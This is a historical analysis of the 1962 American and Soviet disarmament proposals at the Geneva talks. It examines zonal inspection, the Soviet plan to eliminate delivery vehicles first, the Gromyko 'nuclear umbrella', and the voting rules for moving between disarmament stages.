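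The most serious difficulty for the inspected state was that the first zone might contain much of a small missile force. The formula for finding a secret cache also gives the chance of exposing a lawful base. For example, the Stage I cut leaves the leader with 700 of its 1,000 missiles, 70 in each of ten zones, and its rival with 70 of its 100, 35 at each of two bases in different zones. When inspectors have opened three zones in each state, they know where 210 of the leader's missiles are, but not the other 490. There is a 53 per cent chance that they have opened at least one of the two zones containing the rival's bases, and a one in fifteen chance that they have opened both. If they have opened both, the location of every missile the rival owns is known, and the leader could hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack.

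In practice the rival's position might have been even worse, because the Outline left the choice of zone to other governments and did not require a random draw. A government that could see the declared totals for each zone could have picked the zone with the most missiles. The Americans could have reduced this risk by insisting on a random draw, but then governments could not have sent inspectors to a zone they suspected.

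Sohn offered a remedy in November 1962. Each state could keep a set number of strategic weapons in every zone, enough in total to deter an attack. Once a zone was chosen, the state would have perhaps a month to destroy any surplus there before inspectors entered. The inspectors would never learn how many weapons the state had started with, so a state with fewer than its rival could hide this. They would number the remaining weapons, possibly with a radioactive paint that nobody could copy. Later visits would check the numbers on only some of the weapons, to avoid revealing too much about where the state kept its forces. But the first inspection would still show where the weapons in that zone were.

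Other American scholars proposed different ways to increase inspection gradually. Leonard Rodberg suggested opening all sizeable areas of a country from the start but sending few inspectors at first, then adding more as disarmament proceeded. The inspectors might begin with places already open to foreigners and leave military bases until later. Lincoln Bloomfield and Louis Henkin would have let states close their most sensitive areas at first, while inspectors watched the perimeters. They also proposed a serial number for every declared weapon. A missile with no number or a duplicate number would prove a violation, so inspectors could check a sample without counting the whole force. Either plan would have avoided exposing all of a small missile force in the first draw, but inspection of military bases and other sensitive areas would have been weaker in the early years.

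### An untested method

The American government was unsure how well its own proposal would work. The Inspection Study Group, a panel of officials from several agencies, reported on it secretly in August 1962, four months after the Americans presented the Outline in Geneva. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the report the most thorough study of inspection so far, though "but a beginning".

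The panel thought that existing technology could support an inspection system. But it knew too little about how the equipment and methods would perform together, and wanted to test them in the field under realistic conditions. Until then, nobody could say how little inspection would be enough. The panel admitted that many of its proposed methods were probably more thorough than an actual inspection would require.

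To seal a zone, inspectors would have to watch its transport, and the panel expected this to take more inspectors than any other task. It concluded that guarding the boundaries of every zone, as Sohn had suggested, was impractical because it would take too many people. Instead, inspectors would seal only the chosen zone. A state could then move weapons out between the announcement of the zone and the inspectors' arrival. The panel proposed to shorten this gap by planning ahead, to halt traffic out of the zone for a few hours under aerial watch, and to put every available inspector on the boundary before the search began.

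The panel also worried that a government could draw its zones to suit itself, for example by putting all its most secret bases in one zone and hoping that inspectors would not choose it during Stage I. The parties would therefore need rules for drawing the boundaries. The panel also wanted precise declarations that gave every name a government used for a weapon and the map coordinates of each site. It said that the Soviet Union had evaded earlier declarations to international organisations by giving its equipment special names that nobody could match to those in general use.

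American intelligence could probably check declarations of bombers, fixed launch sites, airfields, large warships and missile submarines. It was much weaker at counting missiles and at checking declarations of mobile launchers. The panel suggested that any agreement should cover fixed launch sites as well as missiles, since inspectors could count the sites with more confidence. This would not have helped with mobile missiles, where the zonal scheme was already weak.

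In 1962 the American delegates in Geneva were defending a method that nobody had tried. The government later began field tests under Project CLOUD GAP, a joint programme of the disarmament agency and the Defense Department. Sampling could give only partial assurance, but Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968) judged in *Arms Control Agreements*, a study that began as work for the same agency, that no inspection system could be perfect. They thought a system had to protect the parties' interests adequately, and that even a modest one might become reasonably effective with practice. In 1962 the Americans could not show that their scheme would protect those interests adequately.

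### The response in Geneva

The zonal scheme met the Soviet demand about how much control there could be, but not the demand about what inspectors could count. Finkelstein summarised the Soviet formula as "no more control than there is disarmament". Opening three zones out of ten during a 30 per cent cut would have kept the two roughly in proportion. But in any open zone, inspectors would have counted the weapons a state was keeping, which Moscow still refused to allow.

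Soviet-bloc delegates attacked this principle and did not accept the zones as a compromise. On 24 April, six days after the Americans presented the Outline, Zorin again condemned the inspection of retained arms as legalised espionage. Macovescu of Romania repeated the objection on 5 June, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Forty-Ninth Meeting* (1962). He said the American texts contained the unacceptable idea of control "not over disarmament but over armaments".

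The talks on a nuclear test ban had already shown how far apart the two sides were on access. The Soviet government had insisted on no more than three on-site inspections a year, while the Western powers had first asked for twenty and then for between twelve and twenty. By 1962 the Soviet government had rejected the whole scheme. In March of that year Rusk pointed out that these inspections could have covered at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory each year. Opening one of ten equal zones each year would have exposed 200 times as much. The Soviet government was very unlikely to accept this for a first cut of 10 per cent when it had refused much less access for a complete halt to testing.

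The delegations outside the two blocs were more interested in other parts of the treaty. Lall of India spoke at length on 5 June about time limits, nuclear weapons and the proposed United Nations force, but did not discuss zones. Some of these delegations did have views on inspection. During the talks on nuclear tests that spring, James Barrington of Burma asked how governments would settle a dispute about whether an explosion had taken place. Instruments only record data, he said, and people may interpret the data differently. He suggested an impartial scientific body, acceptable to all the nuclear powers, that could make any inquiries and inspections it considered essential. He wanted inspectors to respond to a particular event, whereas the zonal scheme would have sent them out even when nobody suspected a violation.

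Scientists from the two blocs and from non-aligned countries came closer to accepting incomplete inspection at a conference in Dubrovnik in September 1963. A working group agreed that people had "grossly exaggerated" the chance that a state could cheat by evading inspection, according to the conference's press statement in Pugwash (1963). The group added that inspection had to ease the fear of cheating, and that governments needed some way to deal openly with the doubts that would arise. The eleven Soviet participants did not speak for their government. The statement did not specify how high the chance of detection had to be.

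## The Soviet draft of March 1962: delivery vehicles first, and the Gromyko umbrella

American officials devised inspection by zones because their Outline let states keep most of their missiles for years. The Soviet draft treaty, presented in Geneva on 15 March 1962, a month before the Outline, avoided this problem by requiring states to destroy every delivery vehicle within fifteen months. Inspectors would then have had no lawful missiles to count. In September Moscow offered to let the two powers keep a few missiles, which revived the dispute over retained arms on a smaller scale.

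### From the last stage to the first

Under the Soviet programme of September 1959, states would have disbanded their armies in the second stage and destroyed their missiles, aircraft and nuclear weapons in the third. Clemens and Griffiths point out that, for a time, states would therefore have had nuclear weapons but no soldiers to operate them. The order suited Western governments in one respect, since they wanted to begin with conventional forces, where the Soviet Union was stronger.

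On 2 June 1960 the Soviet government sent 80 governments a revised programme, which became the Soviet bloc's position when the Ten-Nation Committee met again five days later. States would now destroy their delivery vehicles in the first stage and their nuclear weapons in the second. The Soviet government presented the change as an answer to Western criticism. France had argued that disarmament should begin with delivery vehicles. It was only starting its nuclear tests that year, so it had far less to give up than the United States or Britain.

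Moscow implied that it was making a sacrifice, because it was ahead in ballistic missiles, and that in return Western governments should close their foreign bases in the first stage instead of the second. The United States and Britain would have lost their missiles, bombers and overseas bases at the same time. Clemens and Griffiths call these terms "absolutely unacceptable" to both governments. Moscow may also have liked a sequence that set France against its allies, though their study does not claim this.

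There was also a practical argument for the new order. The Soviet government had admitted in 1955 that inspectors could not find every hidden bomb, but a bomb is much less dangerous if its owner cannot deliver it. According to the United Nations summary of the debate of 16 November 1962, Zorin claimed that destroying the means of delivery neutralised nuclear weapons and made control easier. He added that the Soviet Union would have abolished the weapons themselves in the first stage if the Western powers had agreed. A missile in a silo is indeed easier to find than a warhead in a cellar. But an airliner can also carry a bomb, and the Soviet draft of 1962 would have let aircraft factories switch to making civil aircraft.

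### What states would have destroyed

Potyarkin and Kortunov reprint the draft treaty with its later amendments. Articles 5 to 8 dealt with delivery vehicles.

| Article | Weapons that states would destroy | What would go with them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, whatever their range, and all pilotless aircraft | Launch pads, silos, guidance equipment, underground depots and test ranges |
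| 6 | All military aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons | Crew schools; airfields, unless converted to peaceful use |
| 7 | All submarines, and surface warships able to carry nuclear weapons | Naval bases, unless converted for merchant shipping |
| 8 | All artillery able to fire nuclear shells | Fire-control instruments, underground depots and the guns' entire stock of ordinary ammunition |

States would also have stopped making these weapons and closed or converted the factories. They could have kept a limited number of rockets for exploring space, but inspectors would have supervised the plants and examined every rocket and satellite before launch.

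All four articles covered any weapon that could carry a nuclear charge, regardless of how its owner used it, so the first stage would also have removed much of a state's conventional firepower.

Articles 9 and 10 would have required states to close all their bases abroad while they were destroying their delivery vehicles, and to bring home their troops and civilian staff. They would have had to destroy any missiles, bombers or nuclear artillery at those bases on the spot. Host countries would have received the living quarters for peaceful use. Transferring ownership of a base to its host would not have exempted it, because the articles covered any base that foreign troops used. Soviet troops would also have had to leave East Germany, Poland and Hungary, but their journey home was much shorter than the Americans'.

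From the first day of the first stage, before anyone had destroyed a weapon, article 14 would have kept warships in their own territorial waters and nuclear-capable military aircraft in their own airspace. The American fleet would have had to leave the Mediterranean and the western Pacific immediately, while the Soviet Union would have given up much less. Other governments could easily have checked that the ships had left, since a warship on the high seas is hard to hide.

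### Where inspectors could go

In almost the same words, Articles 5 to 8 each gave inspectors control over the elimination measures in that article. Inspectors would have worked at the places where states disbanded troop units and destroyed their equipment. Financial inspectors would have read the records of central finance offices to confirm cuts in military spending. States would have reported on their forces, arms, production and budgets, but only as far as the measures of the current stage required.

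Even with no lawful missiles to count, inspectors would still have had to find out whether a state had kept any unlawfully. If a state had 100 missiles and declared 80, they would have watched it destroy 80 missiles and demolish the silos. The draft did not make clear whether they could also look for the other 20. It expressly gave them access to any place at any time only after the third stage, though a generous reader could argue that verifying the elimination of *all* missiles required a search for hidden ones. The American delegation had concluded that the Soviet programme of June 1960 let inspectors count only what a government said it was eliminating, and the 1962 wording did not clearly remove that objection.

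The draft allowed more inspection of the nuclear industry. In the second stage, inspectors could have visited every enterprise that mined nuclear raw materials or that produced or used fissionable material or atomic energy. The Soviet government had compared such access to foreign trusteeship in 1959, but it was now willing to accept it if states were destroying their nuclear weapons at the same time. This is good evidence that, at least on paper, Moscow would accept intrusive inspection in some circumstances.

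### The changes of July 1962

The first version of the draft allowed four years for the whole programme. On 16 and 24 July the Soviet delegation proposed changes that brought several of the draft's figures close to the American ones.

| | March 1962 | July 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the International Disarmament Organization | 6 months | 6 months |
| First stage | 15 months | 18 months |
| Second stage | 15 months | 24 months |
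| Third stage | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 4 years | 5 years |
| American and Soviet forces after the first stage | 1.7 million each | 1.9 million each |
| American and Soviet forces after the second stage | 1 million each | 1 million each |
| Conventional arms in the first stage | Destroy those of disbanded units | Cut by 30 per cent |
| Conventional arms in the second stage | Destroy those of disbanded units | Cut by 35 per cent of the original level |

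The new ceiling of 1.9 million men was halfway between the earlier Soviet figure of 1.7 million and the American figure of 2.1 million. The percentages for conventional arms matched the American ones, since half of the remaining 70 per cent is 35 per cent of the original total.

The figures matched, but the two sides would have cut different weapons. The Americans limited their first cut to major weapons, which inspectors could count fairly easily. The Soviet amendment covered every type of conventional weapon, and Clemens and Griffiths say that light, easily concealed arms would have made verification "a staggering problem". The amendment also made Moscow's own rule on inspection harder to apply. Under the March text, inspectors could have watched a unit disband and its tanks being melted down. A 30 per cent cut raised Stassen's old objection about unknown totals, because inspectors could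 not verify it without knowing how many tanks a state had kept, and Soviet negotiators still refused to let them count those.

On 16 July the Soviet delegation also adopted several American ideas for preventing accidental war, including exchanges of military missions and rapid communications between heads of government. It added a ban on large joint exercises by two or more states, which would have stopped NATO's manoeuvres.

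By the end of July the two drafts differed by only 50,000 men on the size of each power's forces after the second stage, but they were no closer on delivery vehicles.

### Gromyko's offer

On 21 September 1962 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that his government would make an exception to the first-stage elimination of delivery vehicles. Diplomats called the idea a "nuclear umbrella", and later the *Gromyko umbrella*. American scientists had argued for something similar at a Pugwash conference in Moscow two years earlier. The Soviet delegation put the exception into its draft treaty three days after the speech, on these terms:

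- The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep "strictly limited agreed numbers" of intercontinental missiles, anti-missile missiles and surface-to-air missiles for air defence.
- They could keep them only on their own territory, with the launch sites that those missiles needed.
- They would destroy them by the end of the second stage.

The first stage would still have eliminated all bombers, missile submarines and shorter-range missiles. Britain, the third nuclear power at the Geneva talks, would have kept no nuclear delivery vehicles.

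The two powers would have kept the umbrella missiles as insurance against cheating that inspectors missed, the danger that the original draft had handled worst. If both had destroyed all their missiles and one had secretly kept ten, the cheat would have had a monopoly. If each had been allowed to keep 50, the cheat would have had 60 against 50, and the other side could still have struck back.

The Soviet delegation did not amend the article that required states to destroy all nuclear weapons during the second stage, so the article made no exception for the warheads on the retained missiles. The two powers could have been left with missiles but no warheads.

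### What fifty missiles each would mean

Suppose again that one power has 1,000 missiles and the other 100, and that they agree to keep 50 each.

| Plan | Length of first stage | Leader destroys | Rival destroys | Leader keeps | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Outline | 3 years | 300 | 30 | 700 | 70 |
| Soviet draft, March 1962 | 15 months | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet draft with an umbrella of 50 | 18 months | 950 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

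The leader would give up 95 per cent of its force and the rival half. In a year and a half the leader would go from ten times the rival's strength to equality, and it would also have to close its foreign bases. It could fairly ask what it got in return for destroying 900 more missiles than the rival. The rival could answer that the lead was the danger, because it gave the leader a chance of winning with a surprise attack.

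A simple calculation supports the rival. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. A leader with 1,000 missiles can aim ten at each of the rival's 100, so each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, and the rival should expect to have none left. The American plan would not have changed this, since 700 against 70 and 350 against 35 also allow ten shots at each target. With 50 missiles on each side, the attacker has only one shot at each target, so the rival's force would be half its old size but much safer, with about 25 missiles surviving an attack.

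The leader could no longer disarm its rival, but it would also gain a little. The rival could not disarm it either, and would have less reason to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing everything.

These results depend on the agreed limit. If it were 500, the rival would keep all 100 of its missiles and the leader would keep 500, so the leader could still aim five at each of the rival's. The umbrella would have produced equality only if the limit had been no higher than the smaller force.

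### The missing numbers and the hidden missiles

The first American response was friendly. On 16 November 1962 Dean told the General Assembly's committee on disarmament that the proposal "offered a considerable chance of progress" and that the Geneva negotiators would discuss it in detail. In the same debate, Zorin still offered to destroy every Soviet missile in the first stage. This suggests that Moscow saw the umbrella more as a concession to the West than as something it needed itself.

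The detailed discussion did not happen. When the Geneva committee met again on 26 November, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, demanded that the Western governments accept the umbrella in principle before anyone discussed its terms, though the Soviet text gave no number of missiles. The Soviet Union had long argued that governments should agree on a measure before agreeing on how to check it, and Tsarapkin now extended that argument to what the measure contained. This made less sense, because a government cannot sensibly accept a limit in principle when a limit of 500 missiles would preserve its lead and a limit of 50 would end it.

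The number of defensive missiles was just as important, and the Soviet text left that open too. If 25 of the rival's missiles survived an attack, the leader could stop them all with 25 anti-missile missiles that worked. The same defence would make little difference against a force of hundreds.

The other weakness was hidden missiles. Suppose the leader declares only 950 of its 1,000 missiles, destroys 900 in front of inspectors and keeps 50 openly. With the 50 it hid, it has 100 missiles against its rival's 50 and can aim two at each, leaving about 12. If it hides 200, it has 250 and can aim five at each, leaving only one or two. So 50 lawful missiles would have protected the rival against a small hidden force, but only good inspection could have protected it against a large one.

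The Cuban missile crisis cannot have helped the Soviet case. Within a month of Gromyko's speech, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba that Moscow had concealed. In the November debate, Dean complained that the Soviet Union had not yet secured the on-site inspection it had promised for their removal, which left aerial surveillance as the only check.

On 27 March 1963 the Soviet delegation made a small but important concession, saying for the first time that inspectors could visit the launch pads of the retained missiles. Since 1961 Moscow had refused to let inspectors examine weapons that a state was lawfully keeping. The visits would have helped inspectors confirm that a state had 50 missiles on its 50 declared pads. But inspectors would still have had no right to look for missiles elsewhere, and the other side most needed to know whether there were any.

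### Europe, and the extension to the third stage

Western governments also worried about the defence of Europe. By the end of the first stage NATO would have lost the aircraft, artillery and short-range missiles it planned to use to offset the Soviet army, while states would still have had 70 per cent of their other conventional arms. Fifty intercontinental missiles in the United States were a poor substitute. They might deter an attack on American cities, but an American president might not fire them to save West Germany, knowing that the Soviet Union had fifty of its own.

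Zorin answered the general complaint about Soviet strength in the November debate. He said that Western governments wrongly saw the Soviet Union as a backward country that relied on numbers, and that its forces had the most modern equipment and would sacrifice as much as NATO by giving up nuclear weapons. He also claimed that the two alliances' European forces were about equal, and pointed out that Moscow had proposed a deeper first cut in troops than Washington and had welcomed an Indian suggestion of 1.5 million men at the outset, which the Americans rejected. The troop offer was real, but it did not address the geographical advantage that Dean had described.

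The original umbrella would also have ended a year before disarmament was complete. The two powers would have destroyed their last missiles by the end of the second stage, when each could still have had a million men and 35 per cent of its conventional arms. Armies would have remained in Europe with no nuclear deterrent behind them. Gromyko closed this gap by agreeing that the two powers could keep these missiles until the end of the third stage. Under the July timetable, they would have kept them for three years after the first stage instead of two.

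The sources disagree about when Gromyko extended the umbrella. Potyarkin and Kortunov date the amendment to 28 April 1965, but the Soviet government had made the offer earlier. Clemens and Griffiths, in a study dated 1 February 1965, report that Gromyko announced it at the General Assembly on 19 September 1963. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964) shows that on 10 March 1964 the Bulgarian delegate, Lukanov, discussed an umbrella that would last "until the end of the disarmament process". He cited a numbered addendum to the Soviet draft, the same one that the United Nations paper of 1977 lists as the amended treaty. Moscow had therefore put the extension in writing by March 1964. The 1965 date may refer to a later submission of the same text, or it may be a mistake. The amendments that Potyarkin and Kortunov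 print under that date also let the two powers keep the warheads for their retained missiles, which the 1962 text had not provided for.

### The argument in 1964

By March 1964 the Western delegations were willing to discuss the umbrella, but on terms that the Soviet bloc rejected. Sir Paul Mason of Britain had listed seven points on which he thought the two sides agreed. Lukanov accused him of trying to turn the proposal into the Western policy of keeping nuclear weapons until everything else had gone. Lukanov said the umbrella was an extra guarantee, "not the entire vault of heaven," and that Moscow had offered it because Western governments asked for it. It depended on states destroying all other delivery vehicles at the beginning.

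Lukanov's account is partisan, but it shows that the Western delegates argued that the Soviet plan "overloaded" the first stage and would upset the military balance. Lukanov replied that states would still have large armies, most of their conventional arms and all their warheads after that stage. He also argued that the joint principles of 1961 did not require equal cuts in every weapon at every stage. This was true, but the principles did forbid any state to gain an advantage, and the Western delegates complained that the Soviet Union would gain one in Europe.

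He had a better point about the balance. He quoted Foster as telling the committee that by the following year the most powerful American weapons would have increased by 750 per cent since the talks began. If that was the balance the Americans wanted to preserve, he said, they meant superiority. With each year that passed, a government building missiles at that rate would have had to give up more to accept an equal limit.

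He also objected to Western questions about inspection and technical details. He argued that governments should first agree on what they wanted to achieve and then work out how to verify it. He recalled a Brazilian delegate's warning that the League of Nations disarmament talks of thirty years before had become bogged down in such details. But the number of retained missiles was the substance of the proposal, and no delegation could judge the proposal's effect on security without knowing that number.

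Lukanov claimed that the overwhelming majority of states considered the umbrella realistic. He quoted Burmese and Nigerian delegates as evidence that others shared his wish to remove the nuclear danger early, and an Indian delegate in support of his view of control. All three statements were from 1962:

- On 3 May the Indian delegate had said that if disarmament moved fast, the question of retained arms would become "less difficult".
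- On 21 May the Burmese delegate had hoped that the first two stages would eliminate all nuclear weapons and their carriers.
- On 12 July the Nigerian delegate had found the first stage of both plans unsatisfactory for freeing people from the fear of nuclear war.

All three spoke before Gromyko made his offer, so none of them was endorsing it. The Burmese and Nigerian delegates wanted the nuclear danger to end early, and the original Soviet draft suited that wish better than an umbrella that lasted until the end of disarmament. The Nigerian criticism also applied to the Soviet plan, which left every warhead in place during the first stage.

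Some non-aligned governments took a position between the two blocs in the UN debate of November 1962. The delegate of Tanganyika, like Moscow, wanted states to abolish foreign bases and delivery vehicles at a very early stage. But he also insisted on inspection by an international organisation, which he said would not mean surrendering any sovereignty. The delegate of Mali thought the obstacles were more political than technical, and blamed the distrust between the two blocs. His explanation fits the umbrella well, because each government would have had to trust the other about missiles that inspectors had no clear right to look for. The smaller the lawful force became, the more would have depended on that trust.

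## Deciding that a stage is finished

Under either 1962 draft, the second stage could not begin until someone declared the first complete. Both sides took this requirement from the principles they had agreed in 1961, which called for a decision that the cuts had been verified and the inspectors were ready. The two governments disagreed about who would vote on that decision, how long the vote could be delayed, and whether one country could block it.

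The American and Soviet delegates, who jointly chaired the Geneva committee, tried to merge their texts. On 16 April 1962 they submitted a working draft of the preamble, according to the committee's report to the United Nations. They also proposed joint versions of the general part and of one later article, the United Nations' *Working draft of Part I of the treaty* and *Working draft of Article 4 of Part II of the treaty*. Both titles put the American Outline's phrase "in a peaceful world" in brackets, presumably because Moscow had not accepted it. In the Soviet draft, Part I contained the transition rule, and Article 4 of Part II listed the tasks of the first stage, beginning with the elimination of delivery vehicles. If the joint text followed the same numbering, the drafters reached the main dispute right after the general obligations. Both governments kept amending their own drafts that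 summer and autumn.

### The American vote

The Americans gave the review to the Control Council, the Organization's governing body. All the major signatory powers would have had permanent seats on it, and other states would have served in rotation. In the last three months of Stage I, the Council would have checked whether states had carried out all their undertakings, whether all preparations for Stage II were complete, and whether all militarily significant states had joined the treaty.

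On 8 August the American delegation replaced its original voting procedure. The two versions that Stevenson forwarded differed as follows.

| | April 1962 | August 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in the Control Council | No rule given | Two-thirds of the members, including the United States and the Soviet Union |
| Basis for the decision | The three conditions | The same conditions, judged by "specified criteria" |
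| Extension if a permanent member objects | Up to three months in total | Up to three months in total |
| If it still objects after that | A special session of the Security Council decides | The Control Council votes again under the same rule |

Under the April text, a permanent member of the Control Council could have delayed Stage II by three months. After that, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could almost certainly have vetoed it, including the Chinese government on Taiwan, which then held China's seat. The August amendment cut the number of countries that could block the transition alone from five to two, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans were now writing a veto into the timetable, although Baruch had tried in 1946 to abolish the veto over punishment.

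The Americans did not list the "specified criteria". If they had published a list, a government that voted no after inspectors had reported every item complete might have been embarrassed, but its vote would have stood. The Outline let a state take a dispute about the treaty's application to the International Court of Justice, but even if the Court had found that the conditions were met, Stage II would still have depended on the vote.

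A government that wanted to vote no could easily have found a reason. During Stage I the parties also had to agree on what to do about chemical and biological weapons, how to reduce stocks of nuclear weapons, and the size, command, equipment and financing of a United Nations peace force. If any of these talks had stalled, a government could have said that the parties had not carried out all their undertakings, even if every state had scrapped its 30 per cent on time. The same problem would have arisen before Stage III, by which time all parties would have had to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction without reservation. The United States itself had not done so.

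The Americans did not explain what would happen if the second vote failed too. It was unclear whether the limits on producing new weapons would continue. The Outline restricted production "during Stage I" and required it to end by the beginning of Stage II. If the time for Stage I had run out and Stage II had not begun, a government could have argued that the limits no longer applied.

### The Soviet vote and timetable

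The Soviet rules, which Potyarkin and Kortunov reprint, also required a positive decision that a stage was finished. The Organization would have made that decision, but the draft did not specify which of its bodies would vote. Both the conference of all parties and the Control Council would have decided important questions by a two-thirds majority, and no country would have had a veto.

The Soviet Council would have consisted of the five permanent members of the Security Council and some elected states, with "proper representation" for what Moscow saw as the world's three groups: the West, the Soviet bloc and the neutral countries. Suppose it had fifteen members, five from each group, and needed ten votes to carry a decision. If all five Western members voted against starting the second stage and the other ten voted in favor, the stage would begin. If one neutral member joined the West, it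 would not.

The Soviet draft fixed the length of each stage. Under the amended timetable, the Organization would have had six months to set itself up and the first stage would have lasted eighteen months, so the vote would have come two years after the treaty took effect. The Organization would have reviewed the results in the last three months and reported to all parties, the Security Council and the General Assembly. No article allowed an extension, so to lengthen a stage lawfully, the parties would have needed to amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote and then get the amendment ratified by every permanent member of the Security Council, all their military allies, and an agreed number of non-aligned states.

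The draft did not say what would happen if the vote failed. States had promised to complete the whole programme within five years, but also not to start a new stage without a positive decision, so a failed vote would have put the two promises in conflict.

The two texts also set different tests of readiness. The American text required "all preparations" for the next stage, while the Soviet text required only the additional inspection arrangements "recognized to be necessary". A government that complained that nobody had counted the remaining weapons would have had a good case under the American text, which made that count part of Stage I. Under the Soviet text, a majority could have answered that the count had never been necessary.

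### Which countries had to join first

Under the Outline, the two powers could begin with whichever other states they agreed on. But according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, all militarily significant states would take part in Stage II, and all states with armed forces in Stage III. The Americans did not name the militarily significant states, but it is hard to see how they could have left out China. The Soviet programme of 1959 had put China under the same troop ceiling as the two powers. Neither power would have wanted to cut its forces to 1.05 million men in Stage II while China's army had no limit.

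The People's Republic of China was not a member of the United Nations and had no seat at the Geneva talks, so it could have held up Stage II by staying out of a treaty it had not helped to write. Even if it had wanted to join, it would have needed the approval of the Organization's conference, on the recommendation of the Control Council, because the Outline was otherwise open only to members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. The United States, which did not recognise the Beijing government, would have had a permanent seat on that Council. The parties promised to make every effort to persuade other "states or authorities" to join, and "authorities" may have meant governments that some of them did not recognise. But three extra months would have been very little time to settle a dispute that had lasted since 1949.

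The condition for Stage III was stricter still. A single small country with an army could have kept the two powers in Stage II by refusing to join.

The Soviet draft dealt with this problem before disarmament began. The treaty would not have taken effect until all the permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, along with their allies and an agreed number of non-aligned states. France would have had to ratify, though it was boycotting the Geneva committee. So would the People's Republic, both because Moscow recognised it as the government of China and because it was a Soviet ally. States also had to conclude their agreements on forces for the Security Council before the treaty took effect, while the Americans left the peace force to be negotiated during Stage I.

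The Soviet treaty needed so many ratifications that it was much less likely ever to take effect. But if China had refused to ratify it, no state would yet have scrapped a missile or admitted an inspector. Under the Outline, if China had refused to join, disarmament would have stalled after the two powers had already cut their major weapons by 30 per cent and opened part of their territory.

### A dispute after the first stage

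Suppose again that the leader starts with 1,000 missiles and its rival with 100. Both make the first cuts in full, and the leader then says that the inspectors are not ready for the next stage. This could easily be true, because in Stage II of the American plan inspectors would have had to start checking small arms, transport vehicles, chemical weapons and each country's whole stock of nuclear material.

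Under the American rules of August 1962, the dispute would go as follows:

1. In the last three months of the third year, the Control Council reviews the stage. The leader complains that the Organization has too few trained inspectors.
2. At the end of the year the leader, as a permanent member, requests an extension. The Organization has up to three months to recruit more people.
3. The Council votes. Fourteen of its fifteen members are satisfied, but the leader is not, so Stage II does not begin.

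Under the Soviet rules, the same vote of fourteen to one would start the second stage. The leader would need five other members on its side to block it. If the leader lost the vote and refused to go on, the Organization would report the violation to the Security Council, where the leader could veto any action against it.

Neither treaty could therefore have forced a great power to continue, but the voting rule determined whether it could stop lawfully. Neither text gave a state the right to withdraw, so under the Outline a no vote was the closest thing to a legal way out. Under the Soviet draft, an outvoted power would have had to break the treaty in public to stop, giving other states a much better excuse to stop their own cuts.

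If the process stopped at this point, the two sides would hold the following forces. In the Soviet column, each power is assumed to keep 50 missiles under the Gromyko umbrella.

| | American Outline, after 3 years | Soviet draft, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's missiles | 700 | 50 |
| Rival's missiles | 70 | 50 |
| Forces of each power | Up to 2.1 million | Up to 1.9 million |
| Tanks | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |
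| Nuclear warheads | No required cut | No required cut |
| Foreign bases | Open | Closed |

The two troop figures are not quite comparable, because the Soviet figure includes civilian employees and the American figure covers only people in uniform. The Soviet draft would have left almost nothing to carry the warheads.

If the Americans were ahead in nuclear weapons, as Lukanov argued in 1964, they could easily have accepted a halt after the first stage of their own plan, because they would have kept that lead and their bases in Europe and Asia. By the end of the first stage of the Soviet plan, they would have lost both.

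### Why the leader can afford to wait

A state that is ahead loses little when the process stops, because it keeps its lead. If the process moved from Stage I to Stage II of the Outline, the leader would have to destroy 350 more missiles and its rival only 35. A leader with doubts about inspection can keep its 700 missiles and ask for better arrangements. Those doubts may be sincere, but the leader has no pressing reason to resolve them.

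The rival accepted its tenfold disadvantage only because it expected both sides to reach zero. It could also vote no, perhaps to keep inspectors out of the zones they had not yet searched, but that would prolong its own inferiority. The leader can therefore demand more zones or more inspectors than the treaty promised, and the rival must either agree or remain at a disadvantage.

A careful rival would consider this before signing. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the leader will vote to continue at each of the two transitions. The chance of reaching Stage III is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The process has a 20 per cent chance of stopping at 700 against 70, and a 16 per cent chance of stopping at 350 against 35. For the same reason, the American promise to abolish nuclear weapons in Stage III would have been worth less to Moscow, even if Moscow believed the Americans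 probably meant it.

A fixed date helps a state that fears its rival will not continue. To keep its advantage, the rival has to persuade a third of the Council or openly break its word, rather than simply withhold its vote or prolong a review. Stopping is harder but still possible, and the state that is ahead might well accept a few angry speeches in exchange for 700 missiles.

However, a deadline also helps a government that cheats. Suppose that the two powers have 50 lawful missiles each under the umbrella, and the rival suspects that the leader has hidden another 50. Under the timetable of September 1962, both would have had to destroy their lawful missiles within two more years, which would have left the leader with a monopoly if the suspicion was right. The rival would want to stop after the first stage, while it still had missiles to strike back with. As one of the two powers, it could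 have done so alone under the American voting rule. Under the Soviet rule, five other governments would have had to share its suspicion without anyone having a right to search for the missiles.

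## Why each side preferred its order

Three explanations could account for the order each government defended. Each may have wanted to keep the weapons in which it was ahead and remove those in which it was behind. Soviet secrecy may have made both governments distrustful, Washington because it could not see the Soviet arsenal and Moscow because it feared what Washington would do if it could see it. Or neither may have expected a treaty, and the plans were mainly meant to impress other governments and the public. More than one explanation can be true, but they lead us to expect different behaviour, and the surviving records let us compare them to some extent.

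### The balance in 1946

Military interest alone is enough to explain the order each side preferred in 1946. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe. The Soviet Union was also demobilising, from 11.4 million troops in 1945 to 2.9 million in 1948 according to Bloomfield and colleagues, but its remaining troops were much closer to Western Europe than most American ones. Banning the bomb first would have left the Soviet army without a counterweight, whereas establishing controls first would have kept the American bombs in place while Western Europe was weakest.

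According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. He had good reason to worry, since Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko's convention would have left this programme uninspected.

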